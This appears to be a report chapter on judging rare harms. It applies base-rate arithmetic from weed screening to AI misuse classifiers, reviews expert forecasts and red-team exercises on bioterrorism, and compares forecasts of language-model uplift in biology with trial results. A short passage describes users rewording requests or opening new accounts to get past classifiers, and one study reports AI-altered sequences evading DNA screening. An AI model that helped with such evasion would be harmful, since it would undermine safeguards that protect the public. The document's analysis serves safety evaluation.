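Springborn and colleagues estimate that the net harm of an invasive plant is about 22 times the benefit of a harmless one, which is enough to justify refusing a flagged plant in every row except the first. The reply to Smith therefore succeeds if at least a few per cent of proposed plants are harmful. That seems likely for deliberate imports, but the reply would fail at the lowest estimate of that share. Refusal is easy to justify for pasture plants, because a flagged one is at least fairly likely to be a weed.

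*Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) adds some evidence that the burden on importers would be tolerable. Of 100 plant species introduced to the United States since 1995, the test would have accepted over 70%, held 20% for further evaluation and rejected fewer than 10%. These species arrived too recently for anyone to know which will become weeds, so the figures don't show how many of the rejections would be wrong.

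### Judging a model, a user or a request

The same arithmetic applies to any test for a rare harm, including a search for malicious users of an AI model. Suppose that 100 of a million users intend serious harm, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 malicious users and almost 10,000 innocent ones. Closing all the flagged accounts would do more good than harm only if a malicious user did more than 111 times as much harm as an innocent user gained from the service. Petty fraud probably would not meet that condition, but an attack that could kill many people easily would.

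A developer can also reduce the harm from each false flag. An innocent user loses the whole service if their account is closed, but much less if one request is blocked. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 pass risky requests to a weaker model, so a user who is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though from the weaker model. When each mistake does less harm, the developer can tolerate many more of them. A second check of flagged cases also helps, as it did for plants, where a second screen cut the share of undecided species from 27% to 10% on average.

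Lonsdale's warning about test samples applies here. When a classifier that performs well on an even mixture of harmful and innocent requests is put into use, where almost all requests are innocent, a much smaller share of the requests it flags will be harmful. A developer that reports only the share of harmful requests caught leaves out the share of innocent requests flagged, which determines how many innocent people it will refuse.

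Judging a whole model is different, because there aren't 1,000 comparable releases from which to calculate a base rate. If "harmful" means that someone misuses the model at all, the base rate for widely used models is close to 100% and a test for it is pointless. If it means that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe, the base rate is unknown. The refusal rule can still be applied with an expert guess at the probability, but the result then depends mostly on that guess. Developers can also choose something between admitting and refusing a model, such as staged access.

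The argument about substitutes is also weaker for AI. Gardeners buy a different shrub when Australia refuses a weedy one, and the substitute is usually harmless. If a developer withholds a model, ordinary users lose little because they can switch to a competitor's, but people who wanted to misuse the model can switch too, so withholding it prevents less harm than the rule implies.

A user whose request fails can also reword it or open another account. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past a classifier, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account after repeated flags, but a detection rate measured on single requests will still overstate the protection against someone who keeps trying.

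Plant screening relies mainly on how plants have behaved in other countries. Developers have similar evidence for familiar kinds of fraud and known jailbreaks, which have already appeared on other models, but not for the first model with a new capability.

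## How well have experts and exercises foreseen biological threats?

People who forecast biological attacks have far less history to consult than plant screeners, who can look up how a species has behaved in other countries. Few groups have tried to use disease as a weapon, and most of those failed. Experts have generally named the right kinds of biological threat but have been worse at predicting who would carry out an attack. The large attacks to which they gave sizeable probabilities have not happened, but this is weaker evidence against their forecasts than it may seem, because an event with a 20% chance usually does not happen.

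### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent 132 security specialists a questionnaire about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Eighty-five replied. Among other things, they estimated the chance of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these results for attacks anywhere in the world:

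| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts' estimates of the chance of a biological attack within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the 79 who answered, 32 put it at 40% or more, including four at 97% or more, while only three put it below 4%. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which looks odd because the longer period includes the shorter one. A constant risk of 15% every five years would come to about 28% over ten.

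Some respondents may not have had a definite estimate in mind. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found that answers bunched between 50% and 59%, possibly because many people wrote 50%. They also estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in answers. Nobody can now say what explained the rest, because Lugar did not ask the experts for their reasoning.

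Booker and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of attack has occurred since 2005. This is clear for nuclear and biological attacks but debatable for chemical ones. In Iraq in 2007, insurgents blew up trucks carrying chlorine, killing dozens of people, mostly through the blasts. Lugar had not said how many deaths would count as "numerous".

### What a quiet decade shows

Suppose one forecaster gives an attack a 20% chance in some period, a sceptic gives it 2%, and no attack happens. Both thought that was the likely outcome, since the first forecaster had given it an 80% chance and the sceptic 98%. An observer who initially thought each equally likely to be right should now favour the sceptic by only 55% to 45%.

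Each further quiet period multiplies the odds that the first forecaster is right by 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82. After four quiet periods, the observer should give that forecaster a 31% chance of being right, and after ten, 12%. Testing a 20% forecast therefore takes a run of quiet periods, because a single one provides little evidence.

The median expert behind Lugar's five-year estimates thought each of the four attacks unlikely. A single period without attacks can refute only the extreme answers, such as those of the four experts who considered a nuclear attack within ten years certain. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, nonetheless suggested in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

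The four questions test the forecasts better together than separately. If the risks were independent, the experts' average estimates implied a 20% chance that none of the four attacks would happen in ten years, and their median estimates implied a 33% chance. By those estimates, a decade with no such attack was somewhat surprising. If the same odds had applied in the following decade, the chance of twenty years without one would have been 4% by the averages and 11% by the medians. This suggests that the averages were probably too high, and perhaps the medians too.

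This calculation has two weaknesses. Nobody asked the experts about the second decade, and the risks are not independent, since, as Lugar pointed out, a group that wants one such weapon may well want another. When risks rise and fall together, a long quiet spell is more likely than the calculation implies, so an observer can learn less from it. Lugar put the combined risk at "as high as" 50% over five years and "as much as" 70% over ten, but did not explain how he got these figures. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them, though combining the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%.

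Counter-terrorism work may also have prevented an attack, and it is hard to tell a prevented attack from a false alarm.

Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, calling their predictive ability poor. But in one comparison, they count only the experts who answered exactly 0% as correct. Someone who gave a 5% chance of an attack was therefore counted as wrong when no attack occurred, which defeats the purpose of asking for probabilities.

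The same experts' forecasts of nuclear proliferation are a better test of their accuracy. Lugar asked them how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and described the answers for the next five and ten years as "extremely consistent". For the ten-year period, 60 of 77 respondents expected between two and five new nuclear states, and only eight expected fewer than two. For twenty years, almost three-quarters expected between four and ten. The only candidate for a new nuclear state since then is North Korea, which tested its first device in 2006. Most respondents were about right over five years but wrong over ten and twenty. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, at least when they share the same outlook.

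These experts probably shared a bias. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending, 66 thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation and none thought it spent too much. Booker and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who suspects that the people most inclined to worry about security threats are the most likely to become experts on them.

Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but few later users passed on the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and 105 of them used it with little or no criticism of its method. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Readers of the other 80 would have learned that experts put the risk of a biological attack at about a third, but not that individual answers ranged from zero to 100%.

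### "More likely than not"

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress made a stronger prediction than Lugar's respondents had. It wrote that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists were "more likely than not" to attack with a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. According to Government Technology, the commissioners had spent six months deliberating, visiting sites and conducting more than 250 interviews.

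The commissioners gave one joint judgment, so this forecast has no median or spread. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) later described it as unanimous. But the Arms Control Association reported that one member, Henry Sokolski, had criticised the prediction soon after publication. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commissioners never explained in over 100 pages how they had reached the figure. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, which takes the danger seriously, calls the prediction arguably unsubstantiated.

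The deadline passed without an attack of the kind most readers must have imagined, but scoring the forecast still depends on which attacks count. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, Graham told senators that the forecast covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but it set no minimum number of deaths. In April 2013 someone posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and a senator, and nobody died. In August 2013 the Syrian army killed hundreds of people with a nerve agent, but that attack was by a state. US prosecutors even charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American law defines the term broadly enough to include a pressure-cooker bomb. Most people would call the forecast a miss, though a generous scorer could count the ricin letters as a hit.

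The commissioners could also point to the opening condition and say that governments had acted in time. That is hard to accept, because in January 2010 they graded the US government's progress and gave it an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. If that grade was right, at least part of the decisive action they had called for was missing, and the attack still did not happen.

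Five years without the predicted event count more against the commissioners than against someone who had put the risk at 20%. Suppose "more likely than not" meant 51%. The commissioners then gave five quiet years a 49% chance, while a sceptic who put the risk at 2% gave them a 98% chance. The quiet years shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 2, compared with about 1.2 for the 20% forecast. This is evidence against the commissioners' forecast, but it is far from decisive because that forecast left almost a 50% chance that nothing would happen.

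### Asking other experts

A different panel might have given different answers. The US National Academies invited 10,000 life scientists to take a survey on biosecurity, and 1,570 completed it. They saw a potential but not overwhelming risk of a bioterror attack within five years. This group may not have been typical either. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates, but the National Academies' *Results of the Survey* estimates that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally be doing so. Some respondents may have meant work done before registration became compulsory, or misunderstood the question. People close to the subject may also have been the most willing to answer.

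In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues used the Delphi method, which collects anonymous answers over several rounds, to inform an official review of risky biological research. They argued that judging whether such research endangers security requires first knowing how likely biological weapons are to threaten it, an assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Repeated rounds of answers cannot add to the handful of past attacks that every participant already knows about. No large biological attack occurred in the ten years after the study, but this is only a weak test of high estimates and barely tests low ones.

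A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity compared the forecasts of biorisk experts with those of superforecasters, who are generalists. The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe this century was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.8%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. For human extinction from that cause, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The experts also expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. It will be decades before anyone can tell which group was closer on the questions where they disagreed most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from both kinds of forecaster on related questions about AI.

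*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. As a base rate, this gives roughly a 20% chance of biological warfare in any year. But most of these cases predate the 1972 treaty that banned the weapons, and most involved countries that have since closed their programmes. Milton Leitenberg, a longtime sceptic about bioterrorism, based his argument on the small number of past attacks. His critics replied that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, but Issues in Science and Technology points out that these critics regularly cite past attacks and state programmes in their own scenarios.

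### Programmes and attackers

Intelligence agencies make a different type of forecast, about who has a weapon or is trying to get one. In four well-known cases, these forecasts were wrong in different ways.

| Case | Kind of threat | Actor | Timing or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme | Foreseen | Suspected | Scale badly underestimated |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Foreseen | Missed | Missed |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Foreseen | Missed | Missed |
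| Iraq, 2002 | Once real | Former possessor | About a decade out of date |

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western agencies had identified the right country and the right weapon, but they missed most of the programme. They began to grasp that it employed tens of thousands of people only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

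*Restricted Science* describes Soviet projects that needed resources a small group would not have had, which is a reason to doubt some later forecasts about terrorists. One project took 20 years and teams at three institutes. Others needed about five years and large teams just to move from the laboratory to mass production.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was better equipped than most groups to carry out a biological attack. It had money, trained scientists and several years in which the police largely left it alone, but its biological attacks failed. MIT Technology Review notes that its multiple anthrax attacks in 1993 killed no one. The cult then turned to a nerve agent, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

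By then specialists had been discussing chemical and biological terrorism for years, but the cult was unfamiliar to them. After the Matsumoto attack, the police spent months investigating an innocent local man whose wife was among the injured. American intelligence officials later told a Senate inquiry that they had not been watching the cult. Hardly anyone recognised the 1993 anthrax attacks as attacks when they happened, so a count of known attacks may also leave out failures by other groups. If so, attempts are more common and succeed less often than the record suggests.

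In autumn 2001 someone sent letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. One of them, a man in Florida who died in early October, was the first American in 25 years to die of inhaled anthrax. Anthrax had long been near the top of official lists of likely weapons, and according to the National Academies, there had been warnings that biological terrorism was imminent.

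Most of those warnings concerned foreign states or terrorist groups. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before he could stand trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* also attributes the material to an American biodefence laboratory. If that is correct, forecasters anticipated the weapon but mostly misjudged who would use it.

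They also tended to assume, wrongly, that attackers wanted biological weapons to kill very large numbers of people. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticises policymakers for assuming this about terrorists without analysing who the likely attackers are. Whoever sent the anthrax letters chose a method that frightened the whole country but killed few people.

By preparing for a foreign attack, the United States may have increased one of the risks that forecasters had missed, a domestic attack by an insider. Biodefence research grew quickly after 2001, and by the end of 2007 the FBI had cleared about 15,000 people to work with regulated pathogens and toxins, according to the National Academies' survey report. Nearly all of them were surely harmless, but having more insiders raises the chance that one will become an attacker.

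US intelligence agencies raised a false alarm about Iraq in October 2002, when they judged that it had biological weapons and that most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had once had a real programme, which *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* dates to between 1974 and 1990. The agencies had picked a plausible actor and weapon, but their judgment came more than ten years after the programme ended.

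Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who gave a highly technical account and later admitted making it up. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* argues that many American assessments rely too heavily on narrow technical detail and pay too little attention to the social and scientific conditions that shape a threat. It adds that intelligence analysts have only limited, ad hoc contact with scientific advisers. More contact might have helped analysts evaluate Curveball's claims, but it would not have shown whether a particular scientist was about to send a pathogen by mail.

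The misses and the false alarm are probably connected. American agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, and the embarrassment made them more willing to believe the worst in 2002. An agency that requires less evidence before issuing a warning will miss fewer real programmes but report more that don't exist. The United States later reduced its count of states with offensive biological programmes by a quarter to a third, from a peak of about 13 in 2001.

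### A red team in the desert

Around 2000 the US Defense Department ran a secret project, code-named Bacchus, to find out whether a small team could build a working biological production plant without anyone noticing. The team succeeded using equipment bought on the open market, and its purchases did not expose the project. It made only harmless material.

The exercise was useful because it showed that a competent team with enough money could set up such a plant unnoticed, but it did not show how many people would want to or whether they would be as competent. The red team also had advantages that terrorists lack, such as official backing and no fear of arrest. Aum Shinrikyo failed to make an effective biological weapon despite having years to work and plenty of money.

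The gap between possibility and frequency is easiest to see when the risk is split into parts, as GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does. In a simplified version:

expected attacks per year = number of groups able to try × share that try in a given year × share of attempts that succeed

As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 groups were capable of a biological attack, one in 1,000 of them tried each year, and each attempt had a 10% chance of success, there would be an average of one successful attack per decade. If only one in 100,000 tried each year, the average would be one per thousand years. A red team can show that people like its own members have some chance of success, but it can't show how often capable groups would try, which in this example determines whether the danger is urgent or remote.

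It is still useful to know whether an attack is possible. If a skilled, well-funded red team fails repeatedly, the chance that a real attempt would succeed is probably small, and so is the overall chance of a successful attack. If the red team succeeds, the government has learned of a weakness that it may be able to fix cheaply, even if attacks are rare. But the red team's success is not in itself evidence that an attack is likely.

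It is hard to name a reform that followed from Bacchus. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001, and the ensuing debate was largely about whether such secret work complied with the treaty banning biological weapons. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports the wider concern that American secrecy helps other countries justify secret programmes of their own.

### Dark Winter and other rehearsals

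In June 2001 several American research institutes held an exercise called Dark Winter to test how well the government would cope with a smallpox attack on the United States. Former senior officials played the National Security Council. They soon ran short of vaccine and argued over who had the authority to restrict movement. Less than two weeks into the scenario, about 16,000 people had caught smallpox.

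That number depended heavily on how contagious the organisers assumed the disease to be. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2006) account of Leitenberg's work, they had each infected person pass it to ten others, compared with a historical average of about three. If nothing slows the spread, one case leads to 27 new cases in the third round of infection at a rate of three, and to 1,000 at a rate of ten. The organisers defended the higher rate by saying that few people were still immune and that the imagined outbreak began in winter. Leitenberg also criticised a similar exercise in 2005, Atlantic Storm, for "grossly misleading assumptions" about how easily terrorists could make and spread the agent.

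These criticisms weaken Dark Winter as a forecast of casualties. They weaken its findings about government less, because a vaccine shortage and a dispute over powers would matter even if smallpox spread more slowly. The exercise provided no evidence about whether anyone would attack with smallpox, because the organisers assumed an attack in the scenario.

The United States then bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Dark Winter probably helped make the case, but the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came only months later, and nobody can separate their effects. A campaign to vaccinate health workers reached only about 40,000 of a planned half a million. This was partly because many of them doubted that an attack was likely enough to justify the side effects, and Dark Winter had not addressed the probability of an attack.

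The organisers of a 2019 exercise correctly identified weaknesses in how countries would respond to a pandemic, though they did not predict Covid-19 itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and two partner institutes asked senior health and security figures to respond to a fast-spreading disease that began in the fictional country of Vestia. The participants exposed major gaps in international coordination and information sharing. Covid-19 arrived within a year and revealed similar gaps, which governments had not fixed in time.

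### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make custom DNA use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* testing whether this software would still recognise such sequences after AI design tools had altered them. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

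Some of the screening programs missed a large share of the altered sequences. Before publication, the team brought in the software's developers, several of whom updated their programs. The new versions caught the great majority of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team also restricted access to the most sensitive data and methods.

Of all these exercises, the screening study led most directly to a repair. Its question was narrow, and the people who could fix the weakness took part. Bacchus showed that governments might overlook a hidden plant, a problem that no single organisation could fix with a software update. The screening study left the frequency of attacks as uncertain as before. It does not show that anyone had tried to slip an altered sequence past the software, and because nobody made the proteins, it does not prove that the missed ones would have been harmful.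 Red teams that test AI models face the same limits.

### Scans that nobody has scored

Biologists have also run horizon scans like those ecologists use for invasive species. In 2017 a British and American group narrowed 70 issues in biological engineering to 20 that it considered new, important and little known outside the field. In 2020 a larger group of 38 participants produced another list of 20 and sorted the issues by whether they would matter within five years, in five to ten years or later.

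No one appears to have published a check of either list like the one Peyton and colleagues did for invasive species. The five years have now passed for the five-year issues from 2020, so someone could try, but it would be difficult. The British ecologists had listed species, which either turn up or do not, whereas the bioengineering groups listed themes, such as the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain and the regulation of genetic data. These themes were already present to some degree when the groups met, and it is hard to say what would count as their arrival or as a miss.

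NTI's scan of AI and biology also has this problem, though it should be easier to track over time. Teran's *Risky Business* describes it as the first of the scans NTI plans to run every six months. It covers four trends, including the connection of language models to biological software and the automation of laboratories, and looks ahead 6 to 18 months and then two to five years. The outlook for the first period can be checked soon.

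Some of the scan's predictions could hardly fail. It predicts that over the next 6 to 18 months AI agents "will better integrate" with research tools and that automated laboratories "will proliferate", but gives no amount for either. The scan also predicts that systems will emerge that design, run and interpret biological experiments without human help. In 2009, British researchers had already described a robot named Adam that planned and carried out its own experiments on yeast. Scoring the prediction would therefore require a threshold for how capable or widespread these systems must become.

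Teran compares NTI's scan to a weather forecast, which shows what conditions are developing. Weather forecasters attach probabilities to their predictions and check them every day, but the scan contains no probabilities. The scan forecasts only what the technology will be able to do, and who might misuse it is left to separate risk assessments.

Repeating the scan twice a year suits how quickly the subject changes. At a 2026 biosecurity workshop, CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that the combination of AI and biology had been a "boutique issue" two years earlier and had since moved to "center stage". The two bioengineering scans were three years apart, so a subject could go from niche to prominent between one and the next.

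## How well did experts forecast what language models would add to biological risk?

Unlike NTI, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected probabilities. It did so in two studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. Most participants underestimated how soon models would do well on a written virology test and overestimated how much they would help novices in a laboratory. They expected models to match leading virologists on the test only after 2030, but a model did so in 2025. They also expected models to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but a trial found no clear difference.

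### A test score that came years early

In the first study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. Both groups then considered thirteen scenarios in which models had reached a stated level of ability. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. The experts' median for that scenario was 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

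Years without such an event will be weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. If the risk stays constant, ten such years would move someone who started at 50–50 only to 53–47 in favour of 0.3%.

The participants' dates for the scenarios are much easier to check. Most thought the abilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the same test, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. The institute thinks models had probably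 also passed a second milestone, on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if models enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading developers had to keep their models' weights private and make the models resistant to jailbreaks, and companies that make custom DNA had to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about 90% of the risk added by the models.

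Nobody can check the accuracy of this forecast, because it compares two hypothetical scenarios. It also assumes much tighter control of model weights than exists now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that openly available models were only four to eight months behind the best private ones, and it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. The 0.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk under present safeguards.

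### What the laboratory trial found

The second study concerned a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

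The novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial's results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The next table shows the median forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, and the actual results.

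| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five of the 76 people without models completed all three tasks, as did four of the 77 with models. The difference was not statistically significant.

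The forecast for the group with models was clearly too high. If each member had the forecast 27% chance of success, four or fewer would succeed in only about one trial in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in only about one trial in 280. The 12% forecast for the internet group fit the result better. At that rate, a result as low as the actual one would occur in about one trial in eleven.

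It is harder to say how wrong the forecasters were about the models' effect. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.3, which is inside that range. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had based the number of participants partly on their own forecast, which was too optimistic, and this made the trial less able to test other people's forecasts.

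Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is significant among people who attended almost every session. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to models multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the forecasters were probably right that models help, but they expected that help to produce many more complete successes than it did.

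### Did the superforecasters do better?

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. Virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that the trial planners also underestimated this difficulty, because the tasks proved much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had indicated.

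But the differences between the groups of forecasters are statistically weak. Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with all the experts and found *p* = 0.73 for the internet group and *p* = 0.24 for the group with models. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *p* is below 0.05. The lowest *p*-value in any comparison was 0.065, for the virologists against everyone else on the group with models. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples. That is some evidence for the order, but it comes from one trial with 17 virologists.

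The superforecasters were better than the virologists at predicting how many people would succeed, but not clearly better at predicting uplift. Their median forecasts imply a gain of 8 percentage points, and the virologists' imply a gain of 10. Expressed as a ratio, the virologists' forecast is 1.3, which is lower than the superforecasters' and close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The trial therefore gives little reason to prefer superforecasters for predicting how much a model will help. It also doesn't prove that the virologists understood uplift better, because a ratio of two medians need not match what any single virologist expected.

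### How a high score can go with little practical help

The two studies suggest that people underestimate how soon models will do well on tests and overestimate how much those models will help someone in practice. Both errors are possible because a test measures what a model can do with a clear question written by an expert, while a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. The novice then has to recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand.

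Some of the skill involved, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. As the trial went on, those with models became less convinced that the models helped, while the novices without them grew more confident that a model would have helped, overestimating its value as the forecasters had.

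Help with only some stages of a task is also less valuable when all of them must be completed. If a novice had a 40% chance at each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three would be 6.4%, close to the internet group's result. A model that raised the chance at one stage to 55% would raise the overall chance only to 8.8%. To reach 27%, it would have to raise the chance at all three to about 65%. In the actual trial, only 12 of the 77 people with models completed the DNA task, so no more than 16% could have completed all three, however much the models helped with the other two.

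Tacit skill explains only part of the result. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They report that the original analysis credited 56 people with choosing the right materials for the DNA task, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after incorrect advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. So up to 41% of those with a workable plan managed the hands-on work, compared with 21% on the original count.

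The true figure for novices in general may be lower than 41%, because the people who found a good plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, much of the failure came before the work required manual skill, and a better model could have prevented it.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a defence. They distinguish routine manual skills, which they think a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement about unfamiliar failures, which takes years. The trial supports the first half. Over half of the internet group succeeded at the cell task, which the planners had expected to be difficult because it relies on skills usually taught by a mentor. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022,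 but those students had teachers, unlike the novices in the trial. More than nine in ten of the novices failed to complete the full sequence.

### Would a different study have given a different answer?

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Active Site's participants used models of the same generation, and many of the same ones, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The much smaller effect in Active Site's laboratory therefore probably has more to do with the laboratory work than with the models.

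Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so novices miss some of what a model can offer even in tasks on a computer, before any laboratory work begins. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew whether they were in the group with models.

AISI found a large effect on another written task, in which non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds and probabilities are different. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the group with models had done so, which is 2.7 times as likely.

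AISI's internal studies also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with biological or chemical materials) with a model. This and Active Site's result can both be true, since four of Active Site's novices succeeded with models and five succeeded without them. A success rate shows uplift only when compared with the rate for a group without a model, and AISI has not published that comparison for its finding.

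The age of the models is a more serious problem when applying the trial to current ones. Chan and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one by OpenAI using GPT-4 and one by RAND, that found no significant uplift even on written tasks. By mid-2025, models were giving novices a large advantage on computer-based problems. The tasks differed, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, but a finding of no uplift may go out of date within a couple of years. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and they expect future trials may find more uplift. The models' age does not excuse the forecasters' errors, because they were predicting what the models of mid-2025 would do.

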